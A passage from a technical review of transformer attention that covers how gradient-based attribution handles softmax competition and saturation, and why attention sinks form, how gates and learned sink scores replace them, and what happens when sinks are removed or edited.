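The benchmark result is for all three changes together. Edin and colleagues tested them separately only on a task that takes less compute, ranking input tokens by importance. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with blanks and measured how far the model's output fell, a score called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the same measurement for the lowest-ranked tokens, where a good ranking should produce only a small fall. The table shows their results averaged over five models and six datasets.

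| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without constant normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without halving at multiplications | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gradients | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gradients with the softmax change only | 0.37 | 0.65 |

On average, the softmax change contributes little to the full method on this task and does not help by itself. Its effect varies by model and dataset. Removing the change lowered Qwen-2.5 3B's comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50 on a hate-speech dataset, but improved Qwen-2.5 1.5B's results on five of the six datasets. Most of the full method's gain comes from how it treats normalization and multiplication, neither of which involves competition between keys.

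Edin and colleagues expect improvements on this task to carry over to circuits, since both use the same gradients. They may be right, but they report no test of the softmax change on circuits. There is therefore much stronger evidence that attention self-repair exists than that correcting for it improves explanations.

### Saturation

A year earlier, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had found another way the softmax can make gradients misleading. In *AtP*, they compared attribution patching with exact patching. Attribution patching missed important keys and queries when the softmax was saturated, meaning that a weight was close to 0 or 1.

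Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.99 to a key with a value of 1 and the remaining 0.01 to a key with a value of 0. Patching in a key from another input lowers the first key's score by about 4.6, which reduces its weight to 0.5 and the output by 0.49. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.045, because it multiplies the change in score by the gradient of the output with respect to the score before patching, which is 0.99 × 0.01. The prediction is too small because the softmax curve is nearly flat where the gradient is measured and much steeper at lower scores.

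Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query. They multiply the exact change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, so they approximate only the part of the network after the softmax. In the example, the weights change by −0.49 and +0.49 and the gradients are 1 and 0, which gives the correct fall of 0.49. For all keys and queries together, the correction takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

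Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia-12B with a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, with patches taken from a prompt about Beijing. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many influential keys and queries far too low. Patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests that saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax removed most of them. Kramár and colleagues care most about components ranked too low because they check the top-ranked ones by exact patching afterwards, so ranking a component too high does little harm.

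Saturation and attention self-repair both produce small gradients, but they call for different responses. Under saturation the gradient is wrong, because patching the key has a large effect, whereas under self-repair it correctly reflects the small effect of patching the key alone. For C in the original example, the correction gives weight changes of −0.5 and +0.5 with equal effects, so the estimate is still 0. Kramár and colleagues would count that as correct, because they define a component's importance as the effect of patching it alone.

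Both problems occur when C and D change together. In the version where E has a weight of 0.01, if both scores fall slightly, the gradient is the sum of their separate gradients, about 0.01. Yet masking both keys lowers the output by 0.99. The pair holds 99% of the weight, so it is saturated in the same way as a single dominant key. Recomputing the softmax with both keys masked gives the right answer without changing the temperature, provided the experimenter knows which keys to mask together.

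### Later work on gradient errors

Several later methods also address flat regions. One averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, because a gradient taken at a single flat point underestimates the effect (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path that adjusts to the gradients. *RelP* (2025) changes how importance passes backwards through the network and approximates exact patching more closely than attribution patching does, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

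Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that earlier fixes account only for the curvature at the patched component. They estimate the missing term with an extra backward pass. However, they measured local curvature for the activation functions of MLP neurons, and they excluded the method of Kramár and colleagues from their comparison because it works on different units. Their results therefore do not show that recomputing the softmax is inadequate for keys and queries.

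Zhang and Wang compared GIM with attribution patching as estimates of the effect of patching a single component. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the task about identifying people, GIM's average error on the five most influential components was 55% of the range of true effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching and 3% for the best version of their own method. They do not conclude that GIM fails at its intended purpose, because it aims to find good circuits rather than to estimate single effects accurately. Their comparison cannot show how much of the error comes from the softmax change, because they tested GIM as a whole.

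### The single effect or the joint effect

Edin and colleagues say that whether gradients should estimate the joint effect depends on the causal question. The joint effect is appropriate if the change under study would affect several interacting scores, and the single effect is appropriate if it would affect only one. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

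Suppose C and D are two mentions of the same person's name. An engineer who wants to delete C from the cache needs to know the effect of removing C alone, and that deletion will do no harm as long as D stays. A researcher asking whether the head relies on the name needs to know the effect of removing both. So does someone building a circuit, because testing a circuit means removing everything outside it at once. If the circuit leaves out both C and D because each looks dispensable on its own, it will fail.

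For a component in an earlier layer, the answer depends on where its output goes. Ablating an earlier head that marks names would change both keys if the head writes to both mentions, but would leave D's key unchanged if it writes only at C. Patching the query of the head being studied can change every score at once, even though the query is a single vector. Recomputing the softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, captures that joint effect, while the ordinary gradient can miss it.

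The decision is harder when many layers lie between the change and the head. The number of paths between them grows exponentially with depth, and Edin and colleagues leave predicting which scores a given change will move to future work. The calculation within a single head is much easier. For any one query, at most 99 keys can have weights above 0.01, and the masking formula gives the joint effect of any group of them from the unmodified run. An experimenter can therefore report both the individual and joint effects, and list the keys in the group.

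## Why heads attend to positions that contribute almost nothing

Many heads give most of their attention weight to an attention sink, a position from which they copy almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports strong sinks at the first token in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy cannot lower all its weights to zero. It can still add almost nothing to the output by putting nearly all the weight on a position with a near-zero value vector, called a sink.

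### How a sink silences a head

In the running example, the head outputs 0.2 when the exponentiated scores of the sink, A and B are 6, 3 and 1. If the sink's exponentiated score rises to 396, the weights become 0.99, 0.0075 and 0.0025, and the output falls to 0.005. The head now outputs almost nothing, even though the scores and values of A and B haven't changed.

A head could also produce zero by cancellation. With the original weights and a sink value of −1/3, the sink would contribute −0.2 and cancel the 0.2 from A and B. But if B's value were 1 in the next text instead of −1, the output would be 0.2 again. A sink with a large weight and a tiny value keeps the output near zero whatever the other tokens contain.

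Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink in a silent head must have a small value. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other keys can then contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, which limits how much of the sink's value they can cancel:

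$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention weight on the sink, the longest value vector has length 1, and the head's output has length at most 0.01, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.063.

The first token is well suited to receiving attention while contributing almost nothing. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it carries no information about the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its key and value vectors are both unusually short. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

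Some sinks do contribute to the output. In the vision model DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks with values less than a fifth of the normal length and others with values of normal length. Sinks in the second group add roughly the same vector to every position that attends to them, which the researchers call broadcasting. The first token in the robot policy described earlier falls between the two groups, since its value is small but acts as a bias that the policy depends on.

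### Heads that switch on and off

If sinks let heads do nothing, a head should use its sink on some inputs and not on others. Two earlier studies found such heads. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the first token had the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

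Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in Llama 2-7B whose attention depends on the kind of text. It spreads its attention in varied patterns on code from GitHub, but attends almost entirely to the first token, the attention sink, on prose from Wikipedia. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions of prose. The head therefore contributes little when it attends to the sink.

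Guo and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. Most characters were drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous character, but each of three trigger characters was followed by a copy of the character before it. The trained head attended to that earlier character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Removing the head left the model unable to copy but did not worsen its other predictions.

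Barbero and colleagues add a reason why a large model would need many heads that output almost nothing. Attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers makes the positions hard to tell apart. Sinks slow the mixing by keeping a head's output small. The head needs a sink to do this because its attention weights must sum to one.

### A task that requires a sink

These observations leave open whether a softmax head could switch off in some other way. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one simple task it cannot. Each input is a sequence of vectors. The first is a fixed beginning-of-sequence token, one later token is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Three coordinates mark which kind of token each vector is, and the remaining coordinates hold random content, except in the first token, where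 they are zero. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger's. There it must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the first token. With the trigger at position $j$, the target is

$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

Ran-Milo judges a model by its worst error over all positions and all possible inputs. The theorems apply to models made only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual connections.

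Theorem 1 applies to one-layer models. For any sink strength below 100%, such as 99% of the attention weight, there is an error threshold below which every model has a sink at least that strong. The sink is the first token, and every non-trigger position gives it at least that much weight on all but an arbitrarily small fraction of inputs. The theorem gives no value for this threshold, so we can't use it to predict how strong the sink will be in a model that solves the task only roughly.

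Theorem 2 covers any number of layers but is much weaker. For inputs with the trigger at the third position or later, it guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one or more non-trigger positions after the first. It does not specify which layer or position, and the other layers and positions may have no sink.

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with short texts. At the first position, the head can read only the first token, and the output must be near zero, so that token's value must be near zero. At the second position, an ordinary token can read itself and the first token. The output must again be near zero, so the ordinary token's weight times its value must be small. Extending this to a third position shows that whenever one ordinary token reads another before the trigger, the weight times the value is at most four times the permitted error. This bound still holds with more keys, because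 adding a key to a softmax never raises the weight of an existing one. The proof handles positions after the trigger separately.

If the head gives ordinary tokens a substantial share of its weight away from the trigger, those tokens must have near-zero values. But the head uses the same values at the trigger, where its output must reflect their content. Ran-Milo compares two texts, each with one such token between the first token and a trigger. The two tokens differ in one content coordinate, and the correct outputs differ by half the difference between the tokens. The head's outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they include, and therefore only along one direction. Ran-Milo chooses a coordinate that this direction cannot account for, so the head must make a large error on at least one of the texts.

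The argument uses only two properties of softmax. The total weight cannot fall below some fixed positive amount, and adding a key never increases the weight on any other key. Any attention mechanism with these properties needs a sink for this task, even if its weights do not sum to exactly one.

Theorem 3 shows that the task itself does not require a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. Ran-Milo also divides by the number of positions, excluding the first, so that the head can compute an average. A single ReLU layer solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token at any later non-trigger position. Its scores are all zero except at the trigger, where the tokens to be averaged all get the same positive score.

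Ran-Milo then trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In a one-layer softmax model, tested on 1,000 inputs with the trigger in eighth position, the first token received nearly all the weight at every non-trigger position. An otherwise identical ReLU model was about as accurate and gave the first token almost no weight. ReLU models with two or four layers, several heads per layer and residual connections also developed no sinks. Among the softmax models with these features, all four heads of a small one developed sinks, while at least one head of a larger one did not, which Theorem 2 allows.

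The task closely resembles the apostrophe head's behaviour, but a full language model has more ways to achieve a default output. For example, an MLP could subtract a constant that a head always adds, so the head would not need to output exactly zero. The theorems establish that, at least in this simple setting, a softmax head needs a sink if it must output zero on some inputs and useful information on others. They do not cover heads that are useful on every input.

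### Sinks as a product of training

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue instead, in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, that training pushes softmax attention towards a single key even when the task doesn't require it. They study a head reduced to freely learned scores and values, using gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps.

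Let $u_j$ measure how far the value of key $j$ points in the direction that reduces the loss, and let $\bar u$ be the average of these numbers under the current weights. During training, the scores and values change at rates proportional to

$$\dot z_j \propto a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_j \propto a_j$$

The first expression is the softmax gradient from earlier, with usefulness in place of output. A key's score rises if its value is more useful than average, and its value improves faster if the key already has more weight. Suppose three keys begin with equal weights, and the value of one of them, A, is slightly more useful than the other two. A's score rises, so it gains weight. Its value then improves faster than the others, which raises its score again.

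Varre and colleagues prove that, with a standard classification loss, all the attention weight ends up on one key. This happens slowly, because the total push towards that key grows only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss, the model reaches the target while the attention weights are still partly spread out, and the push stops. Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid or ReLU for each key removes the effect, because each key's score no longer depends on an average over the others.

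The two theories mostly address different questions. Ran-Milo asks which solutions exist, and Varre and colleagues ask which one training finds. If every good solution has a sink, successful training must produce one, but training may still tend toward concentrated attention even if good solutions without a sink exist. Ran-Milo takes the ReLU experiments as evidence that sinks do not come from training dynamics, but both theories predict that ReLU models will have no sinks, so the experiments cannot settle the question.

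A task that any attention pattern can solve is a better test. Varre and colleagues built one by giving each class its own vocabulary. Any single token reveals the answer, so a softmax model should not need to concentrate its attention. But in a model with one layer and one head, the head relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could easily reverse the answer. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers. Training can therefore concentrate attention even when the task doesn't require it, at least in very small models.

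A typical sink combines concentrated attention with a near-zero value, as the first token does in most language models. In the theory of Varre and colleagues, however, the winning key has the most useful value, and that value keeps growing under the classification loss. The theory therefore fits sinks that supply a constant bias better than sinks that suppress a head's output.

Guo and colleagues' account of training also explains the small value. They consider a head that can only worsen predictions on most inputs, because the MLP already handles those inputs. Moving weight to the token with the smallest value reduces the damage, so training raises that token's score. As more positions attend to the token, any content in its value does more harm, so training shrinks the value, and each change strengthens the other. They saw the two changes happen together in checkpoints of the language model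 OLMo-7B. In one late layer, the first token and the full stops came to receive more than 90% of the attention, while their value vectors shrank well below those of other tokens.

In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues use for their proofs, a weak sink can work as well as a strong one because its value can cancel the other keys' contributions. This cancellation depends on the model's assumption that each token occurs a fixed number of times. It is impossible with the random content Ran-Milo uses, and probably also with ordinary text, which varies too much. The most plausible combined account is that heads need a way to switch off on varied text, a sink is the way to do that under softmax, and training reinforces whichever token begins to serve as the sink.

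### Attention without a fixed total

Other attention designs can be used to test how much of this is due to softmax. The table compares five of them using A and B from the running example. The last column shows how the weight on B, including any gate that multiplies the head's output, changes when A's exponentiated score rises from 3 to 9. In the softmax row, the third key is the usual sink. The learned sink score matches it, and the output gate is 0.4, so all three designs start with the same weights on A and B. For ReLU, $n$ is the number of positions.

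| Design | Effective weight on key $j$ | Weight on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a sink token | $e^{z_j}/N$ | 0.1 → 0.0625 |
| Softmax with a learned sink score $b$ | $e^{z_j}/(N + e^b)$ | 0.1 → 0.0625 |
| Softmax with an output gate $g$ | $g\,e^{z_j}/N$ | 0.1 → 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z_j})$ | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| ReLU | $\max(0, z_j)/n$ | 0 → 0 |

In sigmoid and ReLU attention, the weight on one key does not depend on the other keys' scores, so an experimenter can raise the score at A without changing the weight on B. The output still sums the contributions of A and B, and in Ran-Milo's version of ReLU attention, a longer text lowers every weight through $n$.

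Models that use ReLU or sigmoid attention in place of softmax develop few or no sinks. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU in their one-layer model, it learned the task within 200 steps, and the first token's score did not grow, nor did its value shrink. They also report that *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sigmoid attention prevented sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. Varre and colleagues compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, and the softmax model concentrated its attention far more.

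Varre and colleagues also tested normalization separately from the exponential function by training small models with several attention functions, with and without dividing the weights by their sum. Functions with positive weights consistently produced more sinks when the weights were normalized. Sigmoid attention thus avoids sinks because its weights have no fixed total, and normalizing them would remove much of that advantage.

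### Output gates

A gate gives the head a direct way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave the softmax as it is and multiply its output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$o'_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t)\, o_t$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $x_t$ is the normalized residual stream at the reading position, and $w$ is learned. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. In their best version, each coordinate of the head's output has its own gate.

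Keys still compete when a head has a gate. Masking a key redistributes its weight by the usual formula, and the gate only scales the result. Gating can even strengthen competition among ordinary keys. When A's score rises, most of the weight it gains comes from the sink token if there is one. With a gate and no sink, all of it comes from B, so B loses more in that row of the table.

Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters and measured how much attention went to the first token, averaged over layers.

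| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One per output coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

These results support the do-nothing explanation. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close for the current query. A gate that cannot close below one half leaves the sink almost intact, and a gate that does not depend on the input removes less than a quarter of it. A gate shared by all heads removes only about a third, because it cannot turn off one head while leaving another on. A gate on a value depends on the source position, so it cannot close for one query and stay open for another.

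A model also has to learn to use its gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested gating at a much smaller scale. With gates, the average share of attention on the sink fell from 0.316 to 0.261, but training runs without gates ranged from 0.089 to 0.455, so the drop is weak evidence that gating helped. The paper attributes this result to the gates not having learned to stay mostly closed, which left the heads as dependent on a sink as before. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gates can also affect sinks during training, because a partly closed gate weakens the gradients that reach the values through the sink, and so weakens the process that builds the sink up.

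Gating does not remove sinks that broadcast information. In Fesser and colleagues' vision model, it reduced silent sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The gate replaces the silent sink as the way to turn off a head's output, and the head may then use concentrated attention for something else.

### Learned sink scores

A third approach provides a sink without using a token. Each head learns a number $b$ and adds $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, as though there were one more key with score $b$ and a value of zero. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing $b$ at 0. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the learned version, which lets a head attend to none of the tokens.

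The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, but each still depends on all the others through the shared denominator. If $e^b$ is 6, A and B have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, as they do with an ordinary sink. Masking A raises B's weight to 1/7 in both cases. The ratio of A's weight to B's is also unaffected.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink is equivalent to ordinary softmax over the real tokens followed by a gate:

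$$g = \sigma(\ln N - b) = \frac{N}{N + e^b}$$

Here $N$ is the normalizer without the extra term. In the example, the gate is 4/10, which reduces the output of ordinary softmax over A and B from 0.5 to 0.2.

This gate depends on the keys, unlike Qiu and colleagues' gate. Increasing A's exponentiated score from 3 to 9 raises the gate from 0.4 to 0.625 and the output to 0.5. With a separate output gate fixed at 0.4, the output would rise only to 0.32, because a better match at A does not affect that gate.

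Among recent open-weight models, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use learned sink scores, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use output gates, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen2 and 3 use plain softmax. Keys still compete in all of these models, including those designed to avoid ordinary sinks.

A learned score does not always fully replace the first token as a sink. Fu and colleagues note that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that in gpt-oss, the learned sink cannot supply a constant bias because it has no value vector, so the model may still use the first token for that. This hypothesis is consistent with the evidence that some sinks do more than suppress a head's output.

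### The sink's score as a threshold

Fu and colleagues show that an ordinary sink works as a gate too. If its value is zero, the head's output is the average over the other keys multiplied by the weight that the sink leaves them. Let $U$ be the sum of the other keys' exponentiated scores. The gate is then

$$1 - a_{\text{sink}} = \frac{U}{U + e^{z_{\text{sink}}}} = \sigma(\ln U - z_{\text{sink}})$$

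The gate is half open when $U$ equals the sink's exponentiated score. In the example, the sink has 6 and B has 1, so A needs 5 to open the gate halfway. If the sink had 12, A would need 11. The sink's score sets a threshold that the other keys must together reach before the head has much effect.

The threshold applies to the combined total for the other keys, so many weak matches can open the gate as well as one strong match can. Adding forty keys with exponentiated scores of 1 raises $U$ from 4 to 44 and the gate from 0.4 to 0.88, although none of the new keys matches the query well. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer, as one would expect if the weak matches gradually add up to more than the threshold.

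The threshold set by an ordinary sink may vary little in practice, even though the sink's score depends on the query. Guo and colleagues appended 128 different tokens to the same short text and measured the scores in one layer of OLMo. The first token's scores varied much less across heads and appended tokens than those of most other tokens. A first-token sink therefore behaves much like the constant that gpt-oss learns, at least while the head is dormant.

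In a softmax head with a sink, whether a key matches strongly enough depends on the sink's score, whereas in ReLU attention each key's score only has to exceed a fixed threshold of zero. The apostrophe head, for example, responds to an apostrophe because the apostrophe's score is high enough relative to the first token's. If the first token's score were sufficiently higher, the head would output almost nothing, even though the apostrophe's key and value were unchanged.

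The sink therefore helps determine how strongly the head fires, even though it adds almost nothing to the output itself. If the sink's score in the running example fell by 2, its exponentiated score would drop from 6 to 0.81. The gate would rise from 0.4 to 0.83, and the output would more than double, from 0.2 to 0.42, with no change in the scores or values of A and B.

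## What happens when a sink is removed

When an experimenter masks a sink, most of its weight goes to the strongest remaining keys under the redistribution rule, so the effect on the head's output depends largely on those keys' value vectors. If the strongest remaining key is another sink with a near-zero value vector, the output should hardly change. If no other sink remains, the head copies much more from tokens that had received very little weight.

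Suppose the running example is a head in a vision-language model. The sink, A and B are image tokens, and the text before the image contains a second sink with an exponentiated score of 30 and a value of 0.

| Masked | Weight on text sink | Weight on image sink | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Image sink | 0.882 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
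| Text sink | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Masking the image sink frees 0.15 of the attention weight, but 0.132 of that goes to the text sink, so the output barely changes. Measuring only the attention within the image would show a large change, because A's share of it rises from 30% to 75%. Masking the text sink quadruples the output, and masking both sinks multiplies it by ten.

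### Image sinks in vision-language models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied this in ten vision-language models from four families. They used V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, where a box marks the object each question is about (the target). They defined the text sink as the text position that gets the most attention from the question. They counted an image token outside the target as a sink if it got at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, these image sinks got between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

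The keys of these image sinks point in much the same direction as the text sink's key. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average image key $\bar k$ from both keys and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_{\text{text}} - \bar k)}{\|k_j - \bar k\|\;\|k_{\text{text}} - \bar k\|}$$

This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. Measures from earlier work, such as the length of the value vector, failed in at least one family. The key's direction also causes the attention. In four models, giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share of the attention on the image to 91–97%, while random keys of the same length gave them at most 9%.

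To remove the sinks, Zhang and colleagues edited the key of every image token with $c_j$ above 0.5. Let $\hat u$ be the direction of the text sink's key and $m$ the median component of the image keys along it. The edit is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat u - m)\,\hat u$$

Unlike masking, the edit leaves the token in the softmax with a roughly ordinary score. It also leaves the token's value vector unchanged. Moving the component to the median rather than to zero matters in Pixtral-12B, whose image keys mostly point away from the text sink's key. Setting the component to zero only halved the sink's share of attention, because zero was still unusually high for an image token.

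The table shows the results for the four models that have image sinks and let the question attend to the whole prompt. The attention figures are averages over several layers.

| Model | Question's attention on text sink | Accuracy | Same answer as before | Most-attended image token lies on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 73% → 73% | 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 73% → 73% | 98% | 0% → 41% |
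| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 → 0.65 | 71% → 68% | 94% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 50% → 50% | 97% | 0% → 16% |

The text sink gained between 0.10 and 0.21 of the question's attention, and the answers hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image sinks had taken their attention from the text sink. This gain is weak evidence by itself, because the softmax would give most of the freed weight to the text sink regardless of the image sinks' keys. The key-swapping experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of sink work the same way.

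Removing the sinks made the target the most-attended part of the image more often, but only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The attention it received stayed about the same, although under the redistribution rule every remaining weight should grow. This is probably because the heads with strong image sinks gave the target very little attention to begin with, so multiplying that attention added little.

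The answers stayed the same because the image sinks contributed little to the attention output. In the layer where they were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth of the usual length for image tokens. When the text sink took over their weight, it added a similarly small vector that pointed in roughly the same direction.

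Image sinks can still mislead people and programs that use attention to find out which parts of an image a model uses. Zhang and colleagues used the attention map to choose part of the image to enlarge for Qwen3-VL-8B. The enlarged part missed the target 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the edited one.

### Sending the attention to the image instead

Some earlier researchers treated the attention on image sinks as wasted and moved it to the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues also divided the sinks' weight among the other image tokens, so that none of it went to the text sink. Attention on the target rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy did not improve in either model.

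The outputs changed more than they did after the key edit, as expected when the weight goes to tokens with ordinary values. The unchanged accuracy suggests that these models' errors did not come from too little attention to the target. However, the target typically covers less than half a percent of the image tokens, so even three times its original share of attention may be small.

Removing image sinks is usually harmless, but Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so when an image is large, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. A few image tokens then become sinks, but their value vectors have ordinary length. Their contribution is at least as long as the layer's whole attention output, and subtracting it greatly changes the output's direction, so the model depends on what these sinks contain.

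When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images so that the earlier text came within reach, the image's share of the question's attention in those layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Most of the difference went to the earlier text, but little of it went to the text sink. Smaller images also contain less detail, so reach may not be the only cause. The key edit is a poor test in Gemma-4 because it hardly weakened the sinks. In Gemma-4-12B, it changed the output considerably, but the strongest image token's share fell only from 0.15 to 0.13.

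An edit can also do harm by creating a sink. Qwen3-VL-2B had only weak image sinks, but the edit lowered its accuracy from 68% to 61%. In an early layer, the edit had moved the keys of harmless tokens towards the text sink's direction, creating a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times as much attention as it would have if attention were split equally among tokens. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, about the same as the 66% in a second unedited run.

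### Removing the first token

The first tokens of a text are usually the main sink in a language model, and the best-known result on removing sinks comes from dropping them. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted models to process text of unlimited length by keeping only recent tokens in the cache. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model seems to be choosing among. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

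Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator. In a head with 95% of its weight on the first tokens, removing them multiplies every other weight by 20. The head's output goes from almost nothing to an ordinary average of values, and this happens in many heads and layers at once. The image sinks that Zhang and colleagues removed were much less important because the text sink remained.

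The damage varied widely between models. Removing the first tokens raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B, but from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B. Training is one reason for such differences. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in whether every training text began with the same learned sink token. Removing all initial tokens raised perplexity from 18 to 28 in the ordinary model and from 18 to 1,235 in the model trained with the sink token.

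Barbero and colleagues found a similar dependence on training. When a beginning-of-sequence token always came first in training, removing it afterward eliminated the sink and made predictions much worse. Models trained without the token formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first.

The practical advice from 2023 was to keep the sink tokens in the cache, and according to *BellowsKV* (2026), nearly every later method for deleting cache entries does so. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating the sink consistently makes language models perform worse, while weakening it moderately improves them.

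As *ValueDiff* (2026) points out, many newer models have weaker sinks because of changes such as output gates and learned sink scores, so the size of the 2023 effect may not carry over to them. But a built-in alternative to a sink does not guarantee that a model can do without its first tokens. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with Miller's extra 1 in the softmax denominator, and its perplexity still reached 29,214 without any initial tokens.

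Researchers can also weaken the first token as a sink without deleting it. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer. Its content then varied with the prompt, which changed its keys in later layers and made it a weaker sink. In Gemma-3 vision-language models, most of the freed attention went to the image, but in Qwen3-VL, where the first token lost 52 percentage points of attention, almost all of it went to the question and instructions.

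The models also answered more questions correctly on average, but the redistribution of attention may not be why, because the first token now carried information about the prompt. The size of the shift did not predict the gain. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3.6 points over the next best method, although its first token lost only two points of attention, while Qwen3-VL improved by 1.4.

### Substitute sinks

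In some models, removing a sink causes another token to become one. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studied two vision models, DINOv2 and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Both divide an image into patches and add a token that summarizes the whole image. Normally two or three patches per image develop very long residual vectors and become sinks.

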